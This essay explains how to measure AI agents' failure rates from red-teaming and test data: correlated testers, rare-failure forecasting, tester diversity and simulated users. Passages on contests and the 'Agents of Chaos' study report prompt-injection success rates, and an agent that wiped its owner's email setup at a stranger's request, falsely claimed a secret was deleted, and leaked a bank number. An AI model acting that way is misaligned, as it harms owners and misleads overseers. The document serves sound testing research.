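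The 17-fold figure doesn't apply to an AI agent, because Bishop assumed that each fault sits in one piece of code and that longer pieces are more likely to contain faults. A language model has no such pieces. But his example shows why a shop that doesn't yet know what its customers will ask for can benefit from spreading its tests evenly. Testing strictly in proportion to a guess gives good evidence if the guess is right, but can leave a large gap in the evidence if it's wrong.

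### Does fixing what testers find help users?

Companies usually repair the failures that testers find, so the number of failures found may matter less than the failure rate after repair. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared two ways of testing on this basis in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. In debug testing, testers look for failures where they expect them, as red-teamers do. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random from the operational profile and check whether any cause failures.

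Suppose that one weakness causes failures in a share q of all uses, and that a single debug test has a chance d of exposing it. After T debug tests, the chance that nobody has found it is (1 − d) multiplied by itself T times, or (1 − d)^T. If repairs always work, the expected failure rate that remains is:

q(1 − d)^T

A program with several weaknesses has one such term for each, and the terms add up. For operational testing, d equals q, because the tests expose each weakness exactly as often as users do. If there is only one weakness, debug testing is better whenever d is greater than q. If debug tests cost more, debug testing is better when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is greater than q times the number of operational tests it allows, at least when both chances are small.

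When an agent has several weaknesses, debug testing can find many more failures than testing on randomly chosen customer conversations, yet reduce the failure rate less. Frankl and colleagues called this the "debugger's nightmare". Suppose the refund agent is vulnerable to ten clever tricks, each of which turns up in one in a million customer conversations but in 5 per cent of test conversations. The agent also sometimes refunds the wrong order when a customer mentions two in one message, which happens in one in 500 customer conversations but only one in 10,000 test conversations. After 200 test conversations, the staff will almost certainly have found and repaired all ten weaknesses to tricks, but the expected failure rate for customers will have fallen by only about 2.5 per cent. Two hundred randomly chosen customer conversations would probably expose none of the tricks, but they would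 reduce the expected failure rate by about a third.

Frankl and colleagues calculated an example in which debug testers with excellent intuition were less likely to reach a reliability goal than operational testing. A program had one large weakness, which caused failures in 1 per cent of uses, and five small ones, which caused failures in 0.1 per cent each. The goal was to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5 to 1 per cent with six tests. The debug testers aimed one test at each weakness, with a 50 per cent chance of exposing each small one and a 1 per cent chance of exposing the large one. They had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9 per cent for operational testing. But their chance of reaching the goal was 4.1 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for operational testing, because only one of their tests could expose the large weakness.

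The result can also be the opposite, or change as testing continues. In another example, a program had one serious weakness that debug testers were good at finding and 19 smaller ones that they nearly always missed. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate was lower with debug testing. The two methods were equal at around 1,300 tests, and by 10,000 tests the rate was far lower with operational testing. This suggests that a company might start with red-teaming and switch to sampling realistic use, but nobody can know in advance when to switch, because that depends on weaknesses that haven't been found yet.

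Evidence from real software also suggests weaknesses differ greatly in how much they matter. In a 1984 study of design errors in IBM software, which Ladkin (2005) cites in discussing the limits of testing, Edward Adams modelled each defect as causing problems at its own rate. He found that most of the benefit of repairing defects before they trouble a customer comes from a relatively small number that cause problems often, and people find these early in the software's life. Because repairs can introduce new errors, he concluded that for most defects found later, the typical user would do better to wait for a problem to occur than to install the repair in advance.

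The same reasoning applies to a rule against a trick that one colleague invented and customers will almost never use. The rule prevents almost nothing, and it may confuse the agent when an honest customer writes something similar. But neither Adams, who counted problems, nor Frankl and colleagues accounted for how much harm each failure does, although Frankl and colleagues noted that their results could be applied separately to failures of each severity. If the trick costs the shop $2,000 each time it works, the rule may be worth adding even if it sometimes confuses the agent.

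Frankl and colleagues also assumed that repairs never create new failures. This is doubtful for ordinary software and even more doubtful for a language model, because a new instruction or further training can change the agent's behaviour in conversations unrelated to the repair. In the refund example, making the agent more suspicious doubled its failures with ordinary customers, and the formula would not have included any of that increase.

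### When a test finds no failures

After enough repairs, the staff may hold 300 conversations without a failure, but this doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)^n, the same formula that Frankl and colleagues use for a program's reliability. The highest p that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of such a run is very close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

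For 300 conversations, the limit is therefore about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails ordinary customers less than 0.2 per cent of the time, the shop would need about 1,500 conversations without a failure.

The rule depends on several assumptions that are easy to forget:

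- The conversations are a random sample from the population that the claim is about. Three hundred clean conversations with staff support a claim about staff.
- Nobody changes the agent during the test. If the staff find a failure on the 250th attempt and repair it, the count has to start again from zero.
- The people who check the conversations notice every failure. If they notice only 60 per cent, the limit for 300 conversations rises from 1 to about 1.7 per cent.
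- The outcome of one conversation tells us nothing about the outcome of another, apart from what the overall rate tells us.

The amount of testing required soon becomes impractical for very rare failures. According to Ladkin, even the best statistical testing is limited to faults that cause a failure about once in 100,000 hours of operation or more often. He also repeats an argument by the researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini that testing can't make anyone confident that software fails less than once in a million hours unless they were already that confident. Debug testing may well make a system extremely reliable, but Frankl and colleagues point out that it can't demonstrate that reliability.

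### Seventy colleagues are not 700 customers

Conversations by the same tester are rarely independent, because people have favourite tricks and writing habits. Suppose 70 colleagues each hold ten conversations with the agent, the agent fails in 10 per cent of all the conversations, and any two results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. If one of a colleague's conversations fails, each of her others then has a 37 per cent chance of failing.

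With m conversations per person and a correlation of r, we can calculate how many independent conversations would give an equally precise estimate:

equivalent number = total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here that is 700 ÷ 3.7, or about 189. If none of the 700 conversations had failed, the rule of three would give a limit of about 0.4 per cent using 700, which ignores the correlation, or about 1.6 per cent using 189. The shop couldn't measure the correlation from a test without failures, so it would have to take a figure from earlier tests or make a cautious guess.

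Having the same people hold more conversations helps very little. If each of the 70 colleagues held 100 conversations instead of ten, the total would rise to 7,000, but the equivalent number of independent conversations would rise only from 189 to 228. It could never exceed 70 ÷ 0.3, or about 233. Seven hundred people holding one conversation each would raise it to 700. The same formula applies to Ganguli's study, in which about 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 31,000 attacks. If the correlation within each person was also 0.3, which is only a guess, those attacks were equivalent to about 166 independent ones for estimating a failure rate.

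Colleagues who share a chat channel also copy one another. Suppose this creates a correlation of 0.05 between any two conversations by different people, in addition to the 0.3 between conversations by the same person. Each conversation is then correlated with 690 conversations by other people, so the number to divide by becomes 1 + 9 × 0.3 + 690 × 0.05, or 38.2, and the 700 conversations are worth only about 18 independent ones. The small correlation between people shrinks the effective sample much more than the larger one within each person because it applies to far more pairs of conversations.

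Sharing tricks does less harm when the aim is to find failures than when it is to estimate a failure rate. A tester who reads about a colleague's successful trick can improve on it, and the group may find a weakness that nobody would have found alone. But a company that wants a failure rate should keep testers from sharing tricks, at least until they have finished.

### When all customers share one agent

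The formulas so far assume that a failure affects only the conversation in which it happens, which wasn't true in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. For an agent that keeps a single price list, the important question is whether anyone will break it. If the customers act independently and have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of breaking it, then:

chance that someone breaks it = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

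If each of 70 journalists has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the price list, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. If a public shop has 10,000 customers who each have only a 0.01 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 63 per cent.

A few attackers can account for nearly all of this risk. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 customers are attackers who each have a 40 per cent chance of breaking the price list, and the others each have a 0.001 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the 9,990 others breaks it is about 10 per cent, while the chance that at least one attacker does is more than 99 per cent. A test with a representative sample of 100 customers would probably include no attackers, so the shop would appear safe. For an agent like this, testers who are good at attacking it may be more informative than typical customers, even for estimating what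 will happen in use.

The formula assumes that the customers act independently. If all 70 journalists used the same trick, and it worked either for everybody or for nobody, the chance of a break would be 2 per cent instead of 76. But journalists who share ideas can also raise one another's chances of causing a break, so the risk could be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

Tests also need a different unit. Frankl and colleagues observed that, for a program that remembers earlier inputs, a whole sequence of inputs starting from a standard reset state can count as one test. For a shop with one price list, one test is something like a week of trading by a fresh copy of the agent with a new set of customers. Under the rule of three, the company would need about 300 such weeks without a failure to conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of weeks will have one. Thousands of conversations in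 one newsroom over three weeks amount to far fewer than 300 such tests.

The loss depends on whether the damage happens and how long it lasts. If a shop loses $15 on every order while its prices are wrong, it loses $300 if it notices after 20 orders and $3,000 if it notices after 200. An alarm that stops sales when prices fall to zero could therefore cut losses tenfold without making the agent harder to fool.

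### Predicting rare failures from a small test

An agent without a shared price list can also have failures so serious that a single one matters. A test of a thousand conversations may easily contain none of these failures, while the finished product has millions of conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred.

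Language models choose their words partly at random, so a message that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful, the researchers estimated each message's chance of getting a harmful answer, which they called its elicitation probability. They either computed the probability of a particular harmful answer or asked for many answers and counted the harmful ones. These estimates can show a large difference between two messages that both got safe answers, such as a 1 in 50 chance of a harmful answer for one and 1 in a billion for the other.

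They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of messages increases. A test with 1,000 messages shows roughly how dangerous the worst 1 per cent and the worst 0.1 per cent are. To extend this pattern to the worst 0.001 per cent, or about one message in 100,000, the researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They assumed that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of messages above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect such a line.

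To check the method, researchers had an AI model write 100,000 messages for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, asking for instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these messages to predict the highest probability of getting the instructions with any one of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 messages to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

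Some predictions missed by much more than a factor of ten, which is already a wide margin. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the messages instead of just the most dangerous ones. In a smaller experiment, where the researchers checked actual answers for useful instructions, the method was right 75 per cent of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half.

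Jones and colleagues also used the formula from the shared price list to predict the chance of at least one harmful answer among all the messages. This chance could be high even when no message was especially dangerous, because many small chances add up. Their predictions were also fairly good in another experiment, where models with different instructions answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off. That experiment is closer to ordinary use because nobody was attacking the model, but answers to such questions may not show what an agent would do with real tools.

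The largest extrapolation in these experiments was about a thousandfold, because checking a larger one would have required millions or billions of messages. More importantly, the test messages and the later messages came from the same source. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* therefore shows how to correct for the size of a test, but not for a difference between testers and users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also notes that the method needs access to the distribution of messages after release. If the shop applied the method to 700 conversations with its staff, it would get a prediction about 70,000 more conversations with its staff.

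*Estimating Tail Risks* deals with the narrower problem of measuring the chance of a harmful answer to one particular message when that chance is tiny. It uses importance sampling, a form of reweighting. The researchers steer a model to give harmful answers more often, then correct for the steering. This works because they can calculate how much more likely each answer has become. Red-teamers also make failures more common than they would be in use, but nobody knows by how much, so we can't make the same correction.

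### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't change their approach, but real attackers do, which is a problem for every formula above that uses a fixed failure rate for attackers. In the refund example, attackers succeeded in 40 per cent of conversations, but that figure depends on how long they kept trying and what they had learned from earlier attempts. It might have been 2 per cent if they had stopped after one message, or 90 per cent if they had continued for a week.

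If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an 18 per cent chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 64 per cent within 50 and 87 per cent within 100. An attacker who learns will usually do better, and one who repeats a trick that the agent recognises will do worse. The shop should therefore report how success grows with effort, for example the share of testers who had succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 messages, or after an hour and a day. An earlier study that Jones and colleagues cite found that the share of harmful requests that get past a model's rules grows predictably with the number of attempts, so testers may be able to estimate the success rate for somewhat more attempts than they measured.

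Counting testers who give up early as unsuccessful would make the agent look safer than it is. If ten of 40 testers stop after 20 messages, the shop doesn't know whether they would have succeeded by the hundredth message. The report should say what the testers knew about the agent, what tools they had and what they stood to gain. A skilled person is unlikely to spend two days on an attack to get a bag of crisps, but might do so for a $2,000 refund.

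The share of attackers can also change, because those who succeed may come back or tell their friends. If attackers went from 0.1 to 1 per cent of users in the shop's conversations after the fix, and still succeeded 20 per cent of the time, the expected loss would rise from $0.45 to about $4.05 per conversation. Attackers might also succeed more often, because one person may need 140 messages to discover a trick, but if she posts it online, the next person can copy it in one message.

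## Do more testers, or more varied ones, find more failures?

How much adding testers helps depends on why the first group missed a failure. A new tester who thinks like the others will probably miss it too, and colleagues from one organisation often think alike. Software engineers measured this problem in the 1980s, although they were studying programmers.

### Why colleagues miss the same failures

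Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have several teams write the same program separately. They run all the versions and take a vote on each result, which helps only if the versions make different mistakes. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model in which the versions tend to fail together even if the teams work separately, because some inputs are hard for most teams to handle correctly. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers who share a training background or reference materials also tend to misread a specification in the same way.

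The same reasoning applies to testers who miss a failure. Suppose the shoe shop's refund agent fails in two ways. It pays people who lie well, and each member of staff has a 0.1 chance of missing this in an afternoon of testing. It also refunds the wrong order when a customer mentions two, and each member of staff has a 0.9 chance of missing that. The average chance of a miss is 0.5. If misses were independent at that average, two testers would both miss a failure 25 per cent of the time. But they both miss the first failure 1 per cent of the time and the second 81 per cent, which averages 41 per cent.

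In general, for two testers from the same pool:

chance that both miss = (average chance of a miss)² + variance

The variance measures how much the chance of a miss differs between kinds of failure. Both chances in the example are 0.4 away from the average, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16, and the chance that both testers miss is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Because a variance is never negative, two testers from one pool can't do better than they would if their misses were independent, and they do as well as that only if every kind of failure is equally hard for them to find.

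The gap widens as the pool grows. Ten independent testers would all miss a failure about 0.1 per cent of the time. Ten of the shop's staff would all miss it 17 per cent of the time, and almost all of those misses would involve the customer with two orders.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different development methods, according to *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey of the field. For testers, this means drawing from two pools. Suppose the shop finds customers whose strengths are the reverse of the staff's, so they have a 0.9 chance of missing the liar problem and a 0.1 chance of missing the two-order problem. For either kind of problem, the chance that one staff member and one such customer both miss it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, well below the 25 per cent for independent testers. In the formula, a covariance replaces the variance,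 and it is negative when one pool is good at finding what the other misses.

If the shop replaces one of its ten staff testers with one of these customers, the chance that all ten miss a failure drops from 17 to 2 per cent. The shop would need 31 staff testers to do as well. Even a customer who is a poor tester would help. One who almost never exposes a failure by lying to the agent, but has an even chance of mentioning two orders, would reduce the chance of a miss to about 10 per cent.

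The model assumes that testers work separately, that the shop picks them at random from a pool, and that a tester from that pool has a fixed chance of missing each kind of failure. The example counts both kinds equally, although one may do much more harm. In practice nobody knows these chances for undiscovered failures, so the model is more useful for explaining why a test missed failures than for predicting how many it missed. In the worst case, everyone in the pool is certain to miss a failure. For example, if no member of staff would ever write a message that confuses two orders, adding more staff would not reveal a failure that only such a message triggers.

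Engineers have disagreed about how serious the problem is for software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes an experiment in which separately written versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few categories of fault caused most of these shared failures. But *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) cites a 2003 study that examined many independently developed versions and claimed otherwise.

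Varied testers can also share a blind spot if they get the same instructions, such as the keyword lists that some testers in China worked from. Similarly, gaps and ambiguities in a specification are an important source of shared mistakes among programmers who work from it.

### How much is still undiscovered?

Testers can't list the failures they missed, but the failures they found contain a clue. Suppose the staff report 200 failures, which the shop sorts into 30 kinds, and 12 of those kinds came up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next reported failure will be of a new kind:

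chance of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of findings

Here that is 12 ÷ 200, or 6 per cent. For 12 of the 200 reports, the other 199 include no failure of the same kind. Each of those 12 would have revealed a new kind of failure if it had arrived last, so the next report should have about the same 6 per cent chance of doing so. The shop has to divide by the 200 reports, because dividing by the 30 kinds would give a meaningless 40 per cent.

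A related formula estimates how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered. The shop squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If six kinds came up twice, the estimate is 12² ÷ (2 × 6), or 12 undiscovered kinds. The staff would then have found 30 of about 42 kinds, or 71 per cent. Because the missing kinds are rare, they would account for only about 6 per cent of the next findings, but rare failures can be expensive. The true number may be higher, because extremely rare kinds barely affect the counts.

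*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology into software testing. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species she hasn't caught yet. Böhme treated each test input as an insect and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. He demonstrated this by running a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many automatically generated inputs, on a program that reads image files. In this demonstration, a species was the path an input took through the code, together with whether the input crashed the program.

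After 12 hours the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance was less than 1 in a million. By then the estimated share of paths found had risen from 78 to 98 per cent, and another six days added only about two percentage points. Without such estimates, a tester might go by the time since the last discovery, which Böhme found very unreliable.

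No input crashed the program all week. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the next input was no more likely to cause a crash than to reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the Good–Turing estimate therefore gives an upper limit on the risk of an error even when a test has found none.

However, this limit applies only to inputs the same fuzzer could generate. Böhme wrote that all his statistical claims hold only within that search space, and that the estimated total is the number of paths the fuzzer would find with unlimited time. Likewise, the shop's 42 kinds are the ones its staff would eventually find if they kept testing the same way. Customers might run into 50 more. If the shop invited some customers to test and 15 of their first 50 findings were new, it would have good evidence that the 6 per cent applied only to the staff.

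The estimates also go wrong when the method of testing changes. Böhme's fuzzer learns from its discoveries, as human testers do. After ten minutes, it had run 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. The extrapolation for five minutes later was 71.7 per cent, but the fuzzer reached 83.3 per cent.

The way testers share and report failures can also distort the counts. If a member of staff posts a successful trick in the office chat and three colleagues repeat it, a kind of failure seen once is now seen four times. The estimate falls, although nobody has learned anything about the remaining failures. If testers instead report only failures that nobody has reported before, every kind appears exactly once, and the estimate is 100 per cent however thorough the test has been. A shop that wants to use Good–Turing therefore needs its testers to work separately and report repeats.

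### New people or more work from the same people?

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, have to decide whether to recruit new people or encourage the existing ones to continue. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that hosts them. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many discoveries.

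Individuals, by contrast, rarely found many flaws in the same programme, and the rewards for later finds did not rise fast enough to compensate. The researchers estimated that a person's expected payoff at the tenth flaw was about a third of that at the first. They concluded that each person brings a particular combination of skills and ways of thinking, and that companies should focus on recruiting newcomers instead of retaining people who have already done well.

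This fits the idea that varied testers find more failures, but the study can't prove it. If all the programmes had contained the same flaws and attracted similar people, each extra person should have added less than the one before. The faster growth could mean that newcomers had different skills, or that programmes with more flaws attracted more people. Because the data came from rewards, they presumably exclude people who searched and found nothing, which would make adding people look more productive than it was.

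The decline in each person's discoveries also has more than one explanation. Maillart and colleagues found that for each new programme launched in a month, an existing one received about one fewer report, so some people had evidently moved to easier targets. Anthropic's staff also lost interest in their office shop before finding all its weaknesses. A company that starts getting few reports should therefore try some new testers before it concludes that few failures remain.

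### What open contests have found

The best-known early attempt to recruit AI testers from a crowd was at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, where attendees tested a range of models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five other publicly described red-teaming exercises. The paper reports that crowds with little time tended to concentrate on risks that were easy to attack, which could leave harder ones completely untested. Experts with more time chose different risks and explored them in more detail. A large number of testers therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage if they all try the same easy attacks.

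The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) was much more relevant to agents. Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts such contests, ran it in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, such as shopping or handling medical records. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first.

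The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, and the participants achieved every type of violation the organisers had asked for. Prompt injections hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to it.

But many of the 62,000 successful attacks exploited the same weaknesses. The organisers found clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked in many scenarios, and an attack that worked on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same company. The prizes encouraged this repetition because participants could earn more by reusing a reliable trick. The organisers had also written all 44 goals in advance, so participants could find many ways to achieve each goal but would earn nothing for finding a kind of failure that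 wasn't on the list.

### What speakers of other languages found

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised a test of how often language models express cultural stereotypes in Asia. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models in person. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online over 12 days. The organisers told participants to behave like ordinary users and gave them examples of honest and hostile questions, because the two can look similar.

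Knowledge of a culture helped people recognise failures. One participant asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The participant reported this as a racial stereotype, but a tester in California might have seen only three ordinary Asian names.

The in-person participants did the exercise in English and then in a language of their region, and human reviewers decided whether each response the participants flagged was biased. Reviewers confirmed a larger share of the flagged responses in regional languages than in English, except in Mandarin and Hindi. IMDA suggested that the models' safeguards may be weaker in most of those languages, but warned that participants' language skills had affected the results. Part of the gap may also reflect differences in how strict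 or knowledgeable the reviewers were, because people affiliated with IMDA judged the English responses, while each country appointed its own reviewer for the regional language.

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a second exercise, held in January 2026, which tested whether simulated apps would leak secret information. More than 80 people from 14 countries spent three hours attempting the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. The organisers did not let them collaborate. IMDA sorted the attacks into four classes. Attacks in one class succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time in regional languages and 21.6 per cent in English. The gap was smaller in two other classes, and in the fourth, attacks succeeded more often in English (37.6 per cent) than in regional languages (26.3 per cent). An app that is weaker overall in Khmer or Thai may therefore still have weaknesses that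 are easier to find in English.

Vietnamese participants solved the easy tasks within half an hour, but the same approach worked less well on apps in other languages, such as Malay. This is some evidence that each language has its own weaknesses, and testers from another pool help most when that is the case. IMDA's early summary, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), describes a participant who needed more than an hour to get the secret from an app in English but got it immediately in Khmer. But this is one person's experience with one app, and models give different answers to the same message.

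The success rates from these exercises look comparable until one checks what each is a share of.

| Exercise | Testers | Success rate | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore 2024, in English | 54 invited experts | 49.2% | Responses that testers flagged |
| Singapore 2024, in regional languages | The same experts | 67.2% | Responses that testers flagged |
| Singapore 2024, online | 308 participants | 60.8% | Responses that testers flagged |
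| Agent contest 2025 | Almost 2,000 participants | 12.7% | Sessions |
| Agent contest 2025 | The same participants | about 3.4% | Attempts |
| Singapore 2026, in English | More than 80 invited people | 21.6% to 48.2%, by class of attack | Attempts |
| Singapore 2026, in regional languages | The same people | 26.3% to 58.9%, by class of attack | Attempts |

Neither the 2024 figures from Singapore nor the agent contest's rates are failure rates for users. The Singapore figures measure how often reviewers agreed with a participant that a response was biased. If a participant asked a hundred harmless questions and flagged one answer, the other 99 wouldn't count. The contest's rate is nearly four times as high per session as per attempt, because people could try several times in one session.

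In 2024, reviewers accepted about 60 per cent of the responses flagged by invited experts in person, and about the same share of those flagged by more loosely recruited participants online. But the experts averaged about 25 accepted failures each in half a day, while the online participants averaged only about six each in 12 days. The online group still found more in total because it was nearly six times as large. It is unclear whether it also found more kinds of failure, since IMDA analysed only the in-person results in detail.

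The rules affected what both groups found. Participants in 2024 earned bonus points for covering different kinds of bias and for unusual discoveries, a sensible way to stop people from repeating one trick. Because the organisers wanted material for automated tests, they also limited participants to three messages per attempt and gave the most points for succeeding with just one. Participants therefore could not find failures that appear only in the fifteenth message, like those of Microsoft's Bing.

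### Twenty researchers and six agents

A small group with plenty of time can find failures that a contest would exclude. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks testing six agents that ran day and night on their own virtual computers. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, and access to files and a chat server. They ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The testers were members of one laboratory and interested collaborators, and the organisers encouraged them to break the agents however they liked.

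One agent agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. When she asked it to delete the email containing the secret, it had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup. The owner could not use the account until he reinstalled it. The agent claimed that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in his mailbox. Another agent gave an outsider an email about returning some shoes that included its owner's bank account number. The researchers had invented the number for the test.

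The first failure combined a stranger's request, a missing tool, a drastic remedy and a false report of success. A contest organiser would have had to imagine this combination in advance to list it as a goal. The researchers could instead follow up on any odd reply, and the owner was there to see the consequences.

Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that serious weaknesses exist, and they did not try to estimate failure rates. The 11 main cases show that these agents could destroy useful data, disclose private information and falsely report success. They also show how each failure developed, which helps engineers decide what to fix.

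The cases can't show how often such failures would happen to an ordinary owner. The researchers described 11 failures and five cases in which agents resisted an attack, but they chose which cases to write up, so these counts don't give a failure rate. The cases also can't establish which model was safer, because different people tried different things with different agents.

The findings also depend on the setup. The agents had very broad permissions, some of their features were faulty, and the lack of a delete tool contributed to the loss of the email account. A well-configured product might not fail the same way. But the researchers used OpenClaw, free software that people run on their own computers and that can access all their files by default, so the results are still relevant to owners of similar agents.

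Good–Turing estimation gives a rough sense of how much such a group might have left undiscovered. The 11 cases don't allow a valid estimate, because the researchers selected them and found other failures too. If these cases were all the group had found, and each kind had come up only once, the estimated chance that the next finding would be of a new kind would be 100 per cent. A list of very different failures, none of them seen twice, still suggests that the search is at a very early stage.

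### Does a contest just replace one narrow pool with another?

Contests may only replace an AI company's staff with another unrepresentative group, such as volunteers with free time, people who want prize money, or experts whom an institute happens to know. The Singapore exercises were much more varied than most, but everyone invited in 2026 had to be proficient in English as well as a regional language. A shopkeeper who speaks only Khmer might write to an agent quite differently from a Cambodian researcher who also speaks English.

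The objection holds for failure rates, even in a bigger contest, but it is weaker when the aim is to find failures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which discusses the 2024 Singapore exercise, argues that public exercises can draw on the diversity of a whole country or region to find testers who know its norms and values. In the example of the ten testers, one customer with different habits added more than 20 extra colleagues did, although neither group was a fair sample of any population. A new pool of testers is useful if it is good at finding failures the old one misses. A second contest for the same English-speaking security enthusiasts might add very little, however many people enter.

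The evidence that variety itself helps is weaker than the theoretical case for it. None of these exercises compared a mixed group with an equally large uniform group that had the same time, instructions and rewards. The Singapore results suggest that speakers of different languages find different weaknesses, but the apps' languages changed along with the testers.

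## Can simulated users replace human testers?

To find out whether a tester's language or habits reveal different failures, the shoe shop would have to change the tester and keep everything else the same. This is expensive with people but easy with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person using the agent. A simulated user can make the same refund request a thousand times. But it can replace a human tester only if the agent does about as well with it as with people, which hardly anyone had checked until recently.

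### How a simulated user works

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, is a good example. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe its main steps:

1. The simulated user receives a goal that the agent can't see. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, he wants to exchange only the thermostat.
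2. The instructions may add a persona, such as a name, a home town or a personality. The customer with the keyboard is "detail-oriented".
3. A language model reads the instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. The agent replies or uses a tool, for example to look up the order, and the two take turns until the conversation ends.
4. Software checks the outcome. The agent succeeds only if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything the task required.

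Some simulated users can do more than chat. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) gave its simulated users background knowledge and mock tools, so a simulated student could try to start an exam, find that the button was missing and complain to the agent.

Simulated users are cheap, and a shop can repeat a conversation with one detail changed. It can also choose the mix of users, so if 97 per cent of its customers are ordinary, it can instruct 97 per cent of its simulated users to behave like ordinary customers. But the mix is right only if the model actually behaves like an ordinary customer when instructed to. The shop also has to assume that its tasks resemble what customers ask for, and that the software's criteria for success match the customers' own.

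### When people take the simulator's place

Two studies tested these assumptions by giving τ-bench's instructions to people. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o completed each task in five runs as both agent and customer. The easiest tasks were completed every time and the hardest never. Each person then attempted four tasks with the same agent. The participants formed nine groups, most with about 40 people. Six groups were from the United States, with white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) each divided into three age ranges. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

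In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people, mostly English speakers in the United States, attempt all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. They compared these people with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent.

In Seshadri's study, the agent succeeded on 45.2 per cent of tasks with American participants and 50 per cent with simulated users. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with people. Across all difficulty levels, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

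Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time still has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. Another five simulated runs would probably have included some successes too. That selection can't easily explain why people did worse on the moderate tasks, but with only three tasks at each level, chance may have contributed.

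The measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A shop that updated only its simulator might conclude that its agent had improved by nine percentage points. In the larger study, the agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people, but most general-purpose simulators produced a higher rate, up to 77.8 per cent. A shop relying on one of those simulators would underestimate how often its agent fails with people.

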